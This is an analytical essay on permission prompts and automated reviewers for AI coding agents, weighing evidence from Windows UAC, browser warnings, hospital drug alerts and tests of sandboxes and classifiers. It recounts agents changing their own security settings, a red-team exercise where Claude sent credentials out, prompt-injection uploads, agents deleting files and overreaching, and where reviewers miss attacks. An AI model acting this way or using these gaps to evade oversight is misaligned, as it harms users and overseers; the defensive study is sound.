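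For Windows 7, Microsoft changed the default so that UAC still asked for permission when programs tried to change the system, but stopped asking when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explained that customers wanted a better balance between control and the number of notifications. Windows itself had been causing about 40% of the prompts. According to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*, the company promised 29% fewer prompts.

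The new default had a weakness because the UAC level was itself a Windows setting. A security blog at the University of Washington described code from two programmers that could change the level and then gain administrator rights. Microsoft first defended its design, but in February 2009 it agreed to require confirmation for changes to the UAC level too, as CWmike reported in *Microsoft Caves, Will Change UAC In Windows 7*.

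Coding agents can have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected incident reports, including some in which agents changed an editor's security settings without having to ask. Even a product that keeps very few prompts needs some protection for the settings that control when agents must ask.

Fathi gives no count of malicious changes that users refused. The Windows figures are a good reason to cut needless prompts, but they can't show how much security UAC provided or how much of it was lost in Windows 7.

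### Most people heeded most browser warnings

By 2013, many security experts thought it was futile to rely on users to make security decisions. Their evidence came largely from lab studies in which most participants clicked past browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this belief on 25.4 million warnings that people saw while using Chrome and Firefox normally. They measured how often users clicked through, meaning that they went on to the website anyway:

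| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded the warning most of the time in five of the six cases, so they clearly don't ignore all warnings. The malware and phishing figures are especially informative because those warnings rely on Google's list of dangerous sites, which has a negligible false positive rate. The click-through rate is therefore almost the same as the share of real threats that users fail to avoid. Firefox users avoided about 93% of the malware sites they were warned about.

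Certificate errors can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but they also appear when a website's owner has set the site up badly or let its certificate expire. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Some of them were probably right to do so, but the rate doesn't show how many.

Permission prompts are more like certificate errors than malware warnings, and they probably involve real harm even less often than certificate errors do. Akhawe and Felt showed that people often respond well to a warning that is nearly always right, but this doesn't mean they would notice one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones.

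### Why Chrome's rate was twice as high

Certificate warnings in Chrome had more than double the click-through rate of those in Firefox. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit, so the rates don't show which users were more careful. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who sees warnings on two sites, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. That person's click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Allow rules in coding agents similarly lower the approval rate, because they stop prompts for actions the user has already chosen to allow.

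Chrome also blocked some important sites, including Google and PayPal, when their certificates failed, so users could not click through. People would probably have heeded many of those warnings if given the choice. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this difference could explain up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

Chrome's overall figure also hides differences between certificate errors. Users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common error, but 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. They also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to warning fatigue, though some users may have recognized the error from a site they already trusted. In about a fifth of cases where Firefox users opened the dialog for making an exception, they unticked the box that would have made it permanent,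 a sign that some were paying attention.

Technical skill did not guarantee caution. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. People who used Chrome's daily test version clicked through 54.8% of its malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. A few comparisons went the other way, but these results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that developers will review an agent's requests well because they understand computers.

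The study also shows that lab experiments can overstate how often people click through warnings. Two earlier experiments with similar Firefox certificate warnings had found click-through rates between 55% and 80%, compared with 33% in normal use. Changes in the warnings' wording may explain part of the difference. But in one of the experiments, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task, and the same bias could have affected Anthropic's testers.

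### What a new design achieved

Google kept the certificate warning and tried to improve it. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* describes a test of six designs, shown 130,754 times in all, with different images, styling and numbers of steps needed to proceed. A later design used visual cues to steer people towards leaving the site, and in a field experiment it raised the share who did so by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it in Chrome 37, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

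Google got a majority of users to heed the warning by changing how it looked, which suggests that the original high click-through rate had as much to do with the warning as with the users. A critic who saw only that original rate could have concluded that the warning was useless.

Agent vendors can't simply copy this approach, because Google wanted people to heed every certificate warning. Akhawe and Felt set the ideal click-through rate at 0%, partly because losing visitors gives website owners a reason to fix their certificates. An agent can't finish its work if its user refuses every prompt. A better permission prompt has to help people tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Only making the "no" button more tempting would mostly lead people to refuse harmless requests.

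### Doctors are usually right to override alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may warn about an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors can usually override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. American Medical News (2009) published figures on nearly 230,000 such alerts. Doctors overrode 89.6% of those the software rated high severity and 92.9% of those it rated low severity.

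The software had rated 63% of the alerts as high severity, so doctors may reasonably have learned that the label meant little. That could explain why they seemed to barely notice how serious the alerts were.

To judge whether doctors' overrides of alerts were appropriate, pharmacists, doctors or nurses typically check a sample of cases against the patients' records, using criteria based on published guidelines. An override might be appropriate because the patient has taken the drug safely before, or because the doctor plans to monitor the risk. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Across them, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate.

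A higher override rate doesn't reliably mean worse decisions. In one intensive care study in the review, doctors overrode 97.1% of alerts about patients' kidney function, and 87.5% of the overrides were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found a lower override rate of 78.2% for similar alerts, but only 29.4% of the overrides they sampled were appropriate. If both samples were typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 12 of every 100 kidney alerts in the first study and 55 in the second.

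The judgments also seem to reflect real danger. In the same intensive care study, patients had 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. But the judgments could still be wrong. Poly and colleagues point out that when doctors overrode an alert because they would monitor the patient, nothing confirmed that they did.

### Being right 92% of the time can still mean missing half the dangers

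Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, judged the alert and the doctor's response separately. They examined 382 alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul:

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Couldn't be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
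| Alert wasn't relevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Only 28 of the alerts were relevant, and doctors wrongly overrode 15 of them. In the terms used for permission prompts, their catch rate was 46%. But doctors overrode 92.9% of all the alerts, and 92.4% of their responses were appropriate, so they appeared to be doing well and the software appeared to be wasting their time.

A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right about as often as the doctors in the study. If every irrelevant alert deserved an override, that doctor would have responded appropriately to 354 of the 382 alerts, or 92.7%, while missing every relevant one. The overall share of appropriate responses has the same flaw as an approval rate, because harmless cases dominate both. It is useful only when researchers report the relevant alerts separately, as Park and colleagues did.

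With only 28 relevant alerts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. The researchers chose 20 kinds of alert because doctors often overrode them, and their agreement with one another about the doctors' responses was only fair.

Other audits also found some dangerous overrides among many sensible ones. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, sampled decisions by the 62 primary care providers who most often overrode warnings about drug interactions. Even in this group, 68.2% of overrides were appropriate, but some of the others put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. At the hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), doctors overrode 88.2% of alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists checked some of these overrides and recommended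 a change in 3.2% of them. One pair of blood-thinning drugs produced about half of all the alerts, so refining a single rule might have spared doctors many interruptions.

### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed doctors at a Japanese university hospital about alert fatigue. Of the 150 who answered as prescribers, 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them, but 39% said an alert had helped them prevent a critical safety problem. People can evidently ignore many warnings and still benefit from a few.

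The hospital then removed two kinds of alert that it considered unimportant for safety, which had been interrupting doctors about 13,000 times a month. One labeled a drug as "powerful", and doctors didn't prescribe these drugs more often after it was removed. The other warned that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription with seven or more drugs, and doctors had ranked it among the most annoying. After it was removed, the share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point. This alert had apparently been changing some of the doctors' decisions, even though they often saw it as irrelevant.

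The researchers saw no patient harm linked to the change. But they had no comparison hospital, so something else at the same time could have caused the increase.

A larger trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides better evidence. Researchers limited drug interaction alerts to combinations that were high-risk for intensive care patients, and introduced the new alerts to the units in random order. Patients then received high-risk combinations 12% less often, after adjustment for other differences. This gives some support to using fewer, better warnings. But only five of the nine units had used such alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from giving alerts to units that had none. The trial also counted risky combinations, which don't always injure the patient.

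Hospitals can also vary how forceful the software's alerts are. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital where mandatory-level alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1.0%. The combined rate was 33%, which isn't close to the rate at any single level. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the study can't separate the effect of a more forceful alert from that of a more serious problem.

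Some bad alerts should be repaired rather than removed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant to help nurses respond to suicidal patients. It relied on diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general list of problems, when it should have used the reason for admission. Deleting it because nurses kept dismissing it would have cut the interruptions but also removed a warning that some patients needed.

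Another approach is to train software on each doctor's past responses and hide the alerts that the doctor is likely to override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that this has shown promise in studies at single hospitals. But the doctors in Park and colleagues' study overrode more than half of the relevant alerts, so software trained on their responses could hide relevant alerts too. Coding agents that turn repeated approvals into allow rules run the same risk.

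### How far the comparison with agents goes

Chrome users who saw any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four in about five weeks. A developer can get that many permission prompts in a few minutes, so the browser study is weak evidence of how well people review a steady stream of requests. Hospital drug alerts are a closer comparison. In the Seoul emergency department, the software raised an alert for 10.5% of medication orders, while Kiro shows a prompt before 15.8% of its agent's actions. But a drug alert appears because a rule has found a possible problem, whereas many permission prompts appear only because an action belongs to a certain type.

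Hospitals can also review their alerts one kind at a time. A committee can decide that the "powerful drug" alert prevents little harm and turn it off. Agents' requests are harder to review by kind, because a category such as "commands that begin with `python`" includes commands that can do almost anything, and even the same command can be safe in one project and disastrous in another.

Vendors could judge individual decisions, as the hospitals did. They would have some advantages, since an agent's log can show what the user asked for, what the agent did before the prompt and what happened afterwards. But reviewers would lack the published guidelines that pharmacists rely on, and sometimes only the user knows whether a file was still needed.

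Such an audit would also have to be much larger because harm is rare. Park and colleagues examined 382 alerts and found 28 relevant ones. If one permission prompt in 1,000 is harmful, experts would have to review about 28,000 randomly sampled prompts to find 28 harmful ones. At a minute each, that is roughly 470 hours of work, which a large vendor could easily afford.

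## Do sandboxes and automated reviewers stop more than users do?

Weak human review is a reason to replace permission prompts only if the replacement stops more harm. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, its automated reviewer did far better than people on clearly dangerous commands. But in an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, the same reviewer missed most of the harmful actions, and that test didn't measure how people would have done. Sandboxes are harder to compare with users or reviewers, because they block some kinds of damage almost completely and do nothing about others.

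### What a sandbox stops

The operating system enforces the limits of Claude Code's sandbox. These limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts. Anthropic says the sandbox has to restrict both files and network access, because an agent with open network access could send the user's login keys to a stranger, and an agent that can change any file could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network.

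Inside these limits, most commands can't do the damage that a prompt would have guarded against. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but it hasn't published how much harm the sandbox prevented.

A sandbox's main advantage is that it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the deletions mostly happened in Full Access mode, with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review. The agent tried to make a temporary folder by changing the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A sandbox that allows changes only inside the project would have blocked the deletion. To stop it, a person reading the prompt would have had to notice that the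 variable pointed to the wrong place.

A sandbox can also stop harm that the user has unknowingly requested. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a reviewer that checks actions against the user's instructions had nothing unusual to catch, because the instructions came from the user. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would still have prevented the transfer.

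### What a sandbox cannot judge

An agent can do plenty of harm inside its sandbox, for example by discarding a day's uncommitted work. The code editor Zed now runs its agent's commands in a sandbox by default, and forbids changes to the folder that holds the project's version history. That protects committed work, but not changes that exist only in the working files. Zed's reason for using a sandbox is that agents can't be trusted to determine what the user would want. A sandbox can't determine that either, so it only limits the damage from a bad decision.

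Network limits have a similar weakness. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to connect to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher found that a malicious file could get the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the connection because the address was on its approved list. Anthropic fixed this by also checking which account each request belonged to. But an approved address may offer many functions, and someone has to anticipate which could leak data.

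Most coding agents also need some access outside the sandbox to install packages or publish code. In Claude Code, a tired user can approve a command that then runs without the sandbox's limits. Cowork's original design ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and allowed no exceptions. That is safer, but less practical for programmers. Even though Claude Code's sandbox allows exceptions, Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

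### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode doesn't depend on a sandbox. As Anthropic described it in March, it handles each action in up to five steps:

1. Claude Code runs actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with actions covered by the user's narrower allow rules.
2. It also runs edits inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control.
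3. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a separate model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning through the decision before giving a final answer.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

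The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks some facts it may need. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up, though a user who has been following the session might know.

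According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier also trusts only the working folder and the online repositories already linked to the project by default. It blocks writing to a team's cloud storage, for example, until someone adds that storage to the settings. A new user may therefore get more false alarms than Anthropic found in its own tests.

### What the March results show

Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the full process:

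| | Quick check alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it also approved 39 leaks that the quick check had flagged. The quick check would have stopped about six in ten of the overreach cases that got through. Anthropic could have asked the user whenever the two checks disagreed, but with this traffic that would have meant roughly 81 prompts per 1,000 actions, about half as many as Kiro showed before it introduced automated review.

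If these rates held in the earlier example of 10,000 requests with 10 harmful ones, auto mode would block about 8 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. A user with the testers' catch rate and a 97% approval rate would refuse one or two harmful requests and almost 300 harmless ones. Auto mode would do better on both counts, though the rates come from different sets of actions.

The 17% figure is also based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or because someone flagged it afterwards. Overreach that nobody noticed isn't in the sample, and the classifier may miss a larger share of it. The sample also can't be used to compare the classifier with people, because some cases were included because a person caught them.

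In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared version history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. This is a good argument for asking users, who know what they meant, though their knowledge only helps if they read the permission prompt.

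### What changed after outside testing

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

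Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are better evidence because Anthropic had adjusted the classifier to handle the shared ones. If the classifier had initially missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the changes would have cut that to about 8%. The improvement therefore seems real, although attacks built to find weaknesses don't measure how often auto mode misses harm in ordinary work.

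By August, Anthropic had also made some actions impossible to approve in auto mode, including sending code or secrets to an outside party. Users who want to take these actions must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This seems to address the February exercise, since a user's instruction no longer counts as permission for a leak. Anthropic also now shows the classifier which changes are uncommitted before it rules on a command that could discard them.

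Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks that used hidden instructions, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the agents resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

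The results for Codex are better evidence of how much protections outside the agent help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Some of the reduction may be due to the sandbox, which Full Access turns off and Auto-review leaves on. A competitor of OpenAI paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Researchers have since got attacks past automated reviewers of this kind.

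### Auto-review and "Approve for me"

With OpenAI's Auto-review, which judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox, agents stop for the user about 200 times less often than with manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved and caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. The overreach test did not include human reviewers for comparison.

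Auto-review receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI, it receives the agent's messages to the user and the results of earlier actions, and it can occasionally look things up before deciding. This might help it interpret an unusual request, but it also exposes it to misleading text. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and results, the classifier did worse on overreach.

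Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands during testing. The reviewer also can't detect harm inside the sandbox, and the researchers don't expect it to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. The 99.3% catch rate for hidden instructions covers three kinds of attack: running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI included other kinds, such as deleting or altering data, the rate fell to 90.2%. The researchers say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, so the catch rate depends partly on what counts as serious enough.

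"Approve for me" in Amazon's Kiro first applies any rules the user has set. A model then reviews each remaining action and can allow it, block it or refer it to the user when the decision is unclear. After three steps in a row with a blocked action, Kiro goes back to prompting the user and includes the reason in the prompt. In Giri and Raina's examples, it allows a new line in a change log but blocks a command that would turn off a project's automatic checks.

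In a week of internal use, the model reviewed about 30% of actions and sent only about 2% of those to the user, so users got far fewer interruptions. But Giri and Raina don't report what share of harmful actions it caught, so their post doesn't show that the reviewer stops more harm than Kiro's users did. Passing uncertain cases to the user is sensible only if the model identifies those cases reliably.

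### When the request is ambiguous

Auto mode did much worse in a test by Ji and colleagues, letting through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. They wrote 128 instructions for routine work on servers and software releases. Each made the goal clear but left something else open, such as which items to change, how much the action could affect or how risky it was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decisions with an answer key.

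One reason for the misses is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. When an agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited a file to get the same result. The miss rate was highest, 92.9%, on tasks that involved cleaning up old files. Claude Code's manual mode would normally have asked about edits inside the project, though users might still have approved them.

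Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks its decisions were almost no help in telling the two apart.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually difficult tasks. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a later benchmark for reviewers of agents' actions, adds that blocking may have been right in some of the supposedly harmless cases, since it was unclear what the user had allowed. That makes the false alarms less troubling, but the misses are still a problem.

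The test took place in April, before most of the improvements that Anthropic announced in August. Showing the classifier more of the project could help with some ambiguous commands, but the August list doesn't include reviewing ordinary edits inside the project, so that gap may remain. Certain sensitive files are an exception. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code automatically approves changes to them only in bypass mode or in a planning session where bypass is available.

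Repeating the test on the current version would show how much has changed. Giving the same requests to the people who wrote the instructions would be more useful, because they would know what they had meant. That knowledge may give them the greatest advantage over a model on ambiguous tasks.

### When the command hides what it does

Some commands, like the malicious script in Wauters's game, run code that the command itself doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, which usually deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. It might remove only temporary files in one project, but the source code and its entire history in another. A person or a model that sees only the command can't tell which it will do.

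The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and command. They first tested a reviewer that read the conversation and the command. They then had it predict the command's effects, and finally showed it what happened when the command ran in a disposable copy of the project:

| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
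|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without seeing the effects, the reviewer could prevent much of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless tasks. When it saw them, it allowed almost all of the harmless tasks, though slightly more harm got through than with predictions. The extra evidence raised the cost only a little, from $0.017 to $0.019 per task on the researchers' main benchmark.

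They also tested Claude Code's auto mode, with an OpenAI model replacing Anthropic's classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. On 682 tasks with many kinds of possible harm, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the same model ran without approval. Those runs used different agent software, so the review process may not explain the whole difference. On the tasks with hidden damage, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode. This fell to 6.9% when the researchers kept Claude Code and both models but switched to reviewing observed effects.

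This method has limits. The test copy had no network access, because nobody can undo a message once it leaves the computer. A malicious program might also behave well in the copy and cause damage later, a possibility the researchers didn't test. Still, the results suggest that better information may help a reviewer more than stricter instructions, and the same could be true of the people who answer prompts.

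### How often did real sessions end in serious harm?

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had requested it. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

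Unlike the tester study, this comparison counts harm from real work. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. In this invented example, both modes are equally safe:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with severe harm | 63 | 63 |
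| Severe harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The safety system might flag auto mode sessions more often because they run longer, or because it also detects harmful attempts that the classifier blocked. If it flagged manual sessions more often instead, the published figures would understate auto mode's real advantage.

Users also chose their mode, and some keep manual review for the most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure so that he can check each action. Anthropic gives its users similar advice. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities to damage a live database, even if the people in them review carefully. The opposite bias is also possible, because developers who let an agent run all night give it more time to do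 something harmful.

Some of the manual sessions may have had little manual review, because many users had allow rules broad enough to let almost any code run without a prompt. If the severe harm came from commands that ran this way, it would be evidence against broad allow rules but wouldn't show that people approve harmful requests.

The comparison is also weak evidence against the idea that prompts deter agents from attempting harm, because it omits sessions where a prompt deterred the agent completely and left the safety system nothing to flag. Deterrence could therefore have made manual approval much safer overall without making harm less severe in the flagged manual sessions. The result suggests only that prompts often failed to prevent serious damage once a manual session had gone wrong enough to be flagged. A count of severe harm across all sessions would be more informative, especially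 if Anthropic had assigned the modes at random.

Gusto found that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Some of the blocks were probably justified, though. Anthropic describes a justified block at its own company, in which Claude was asked for read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

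### When everyone has the same reviewer

An automated reviewer's mistakes may repeat across all of its users. If 100,000 people install the same malicious package and respond like Anthropic's testers, about 13,600 will refuse its dangerous command and 86,400 will approve it. An automated reviewer that misses 11% of such commands does much better on average, but it may block this command for nearly everyone or allow it for nearly everyone.

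When many users rely on the same automated reviewer, its blind spots matter less for agents' ordinary mistakes than for attacks. Agents work on different projects and go wrong in different ways, so the reviewer's average miss rate is a reasonable guide to the total harm from mistakes. An attacker, however, can look for a command that the reviewer allows and use it against everyone. The miss may also go unnoticed for longer, because no suspicious users have refused the command and warned the others.

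People's mistakes overlap too. Most players of Wauters's game approved the same malicious script, and Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands the automated reviewer had missed.

A shared mistake is also easier to repair. When Apollo found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic could improve it for all of its users at once, which nobody can do for a habit of clicking "yes". But the vendor has to find out about the mistake first, so outside testing and records of harmful actions matter more when one reviewer protects many people.

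Using reviewers from different companies might reduce the overlap, but Kiro's reviewer currently uses a model from Anthropic, so it may share some of auto mode's blind spots. In *Shall We Approve?*, five text-based approval systems used different models and rules, yet harm still occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of the main tasks under each. A second reviewer that reads the same command may repeat the first one's mistake.

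A sandbox can limit what a command does without having to recognize it as dangerous. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a setup for the company's own staff in which employees can't turn off the sandbox, a network policy blocks some destinations, and Auto-review handles requests that go beyond the limits. Security staff can check detailed logs afterwards. Anthropic supports combining its sandbox with auto mode but doesn't require it. Without the sandbox, a command that auto mode's classifier wrongly allows can generally reach anything the user can.

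## Do people review more carefully when fewer prompts remain?

One compromise is to let agents do routine work without asking and keep permission prompts for the few actions that matter. This works only if people pay more attention to the remaining prompts and those prompts include most of the harmful requests. The closest experiment found little sign that attention improves, and choosing which actions should require a prompt has proved hard.

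Suppose that actions without a prompt simply run. Cutting prompts then stops more harm than before only if:

share of harmful requests still shown × new catch rate > old catch rate

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If similar users caught 50% when they saw fewer prompts, cutting prompts would help as long as more than 27% of harmful requests still triggered a prompt. But a user who already catches 80% would need to see more than 80% of harmful requests to do better than before, even with perfect attention. A sandbox or automated reviewer that stops some of the unprompted harm lowers these thresholds.

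Showing fewer prompts may not make people much more careful. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If fewer prompts only kept people as alert as they were at the start, the remaining prompts would have to cover at least 80% of harmful requests for people to refuse as many as they do when every prompt is shown. Making people more careful than that would require something else, such as prompts that are easier to judge or users who expect the prompts to matter.

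### An experiment with 18, 10 or 11 prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, compared three ways of asking users for permission. The analysis covered 113 US adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet, reading private messages or posting publicly about the user's trip.

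- In the approve-everything design, 34 people decided on all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model let 8 actions run and asked 44 people about the other 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach.
- With rules set in advance, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

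| | Approve everything | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Comparing the first two designs tests most directly whether attention recovers. Both groups saw prompts for the same seven cases of overreach, but the automated review group saw eight fewer prompts for necessary actions. If routine prompts had been making people less attentive, this group should have refused more overreach. It refused slightly less, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

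People in the automated review group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8. They may not have been more careful, though, because overreach made up 7 of their 10 prompts, and an unexpected purchase probably takes longer to consider than a routine calendar entry.

The experiment can't rule out that fewer prompts would lead people to review more carefully in everyday use. Participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Cutting 300 prompts a day to 10 could have a much larger effect. Participants also had no money or data of their own at stake.

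Some of the overreach may not have bothered participants. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which at least 84% of each group approved. The public post is more worrying, since strangers could learn from it that the user's home is empty. Participants approved it 21% of the time when every action needed their approval, 30% with automated review and 48% with rules.

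### Why rules set in advance blocked less

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which deferred those decisions until a prompt appeared. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and no necessary actions, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That was reasonable, because they couldn't have known what the assistant would try. But they then approved 133 of the 199 prompts that involved overreach.

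Some people approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the matching action because their rule was set to "ask". Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

The approval rates were 40.3% and 46.1% in the first two designs and 66.8% with rules. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory and doesn't conclude that writing rules makes people more permissive. In the first two designs, everyone saw a prompt for every case of overreach. With rules, people saw one only if they had chosen "ask". Those who chose "never" were presumably the most cautious, and the absence of their likely refusals would by itself raise the approval rate.

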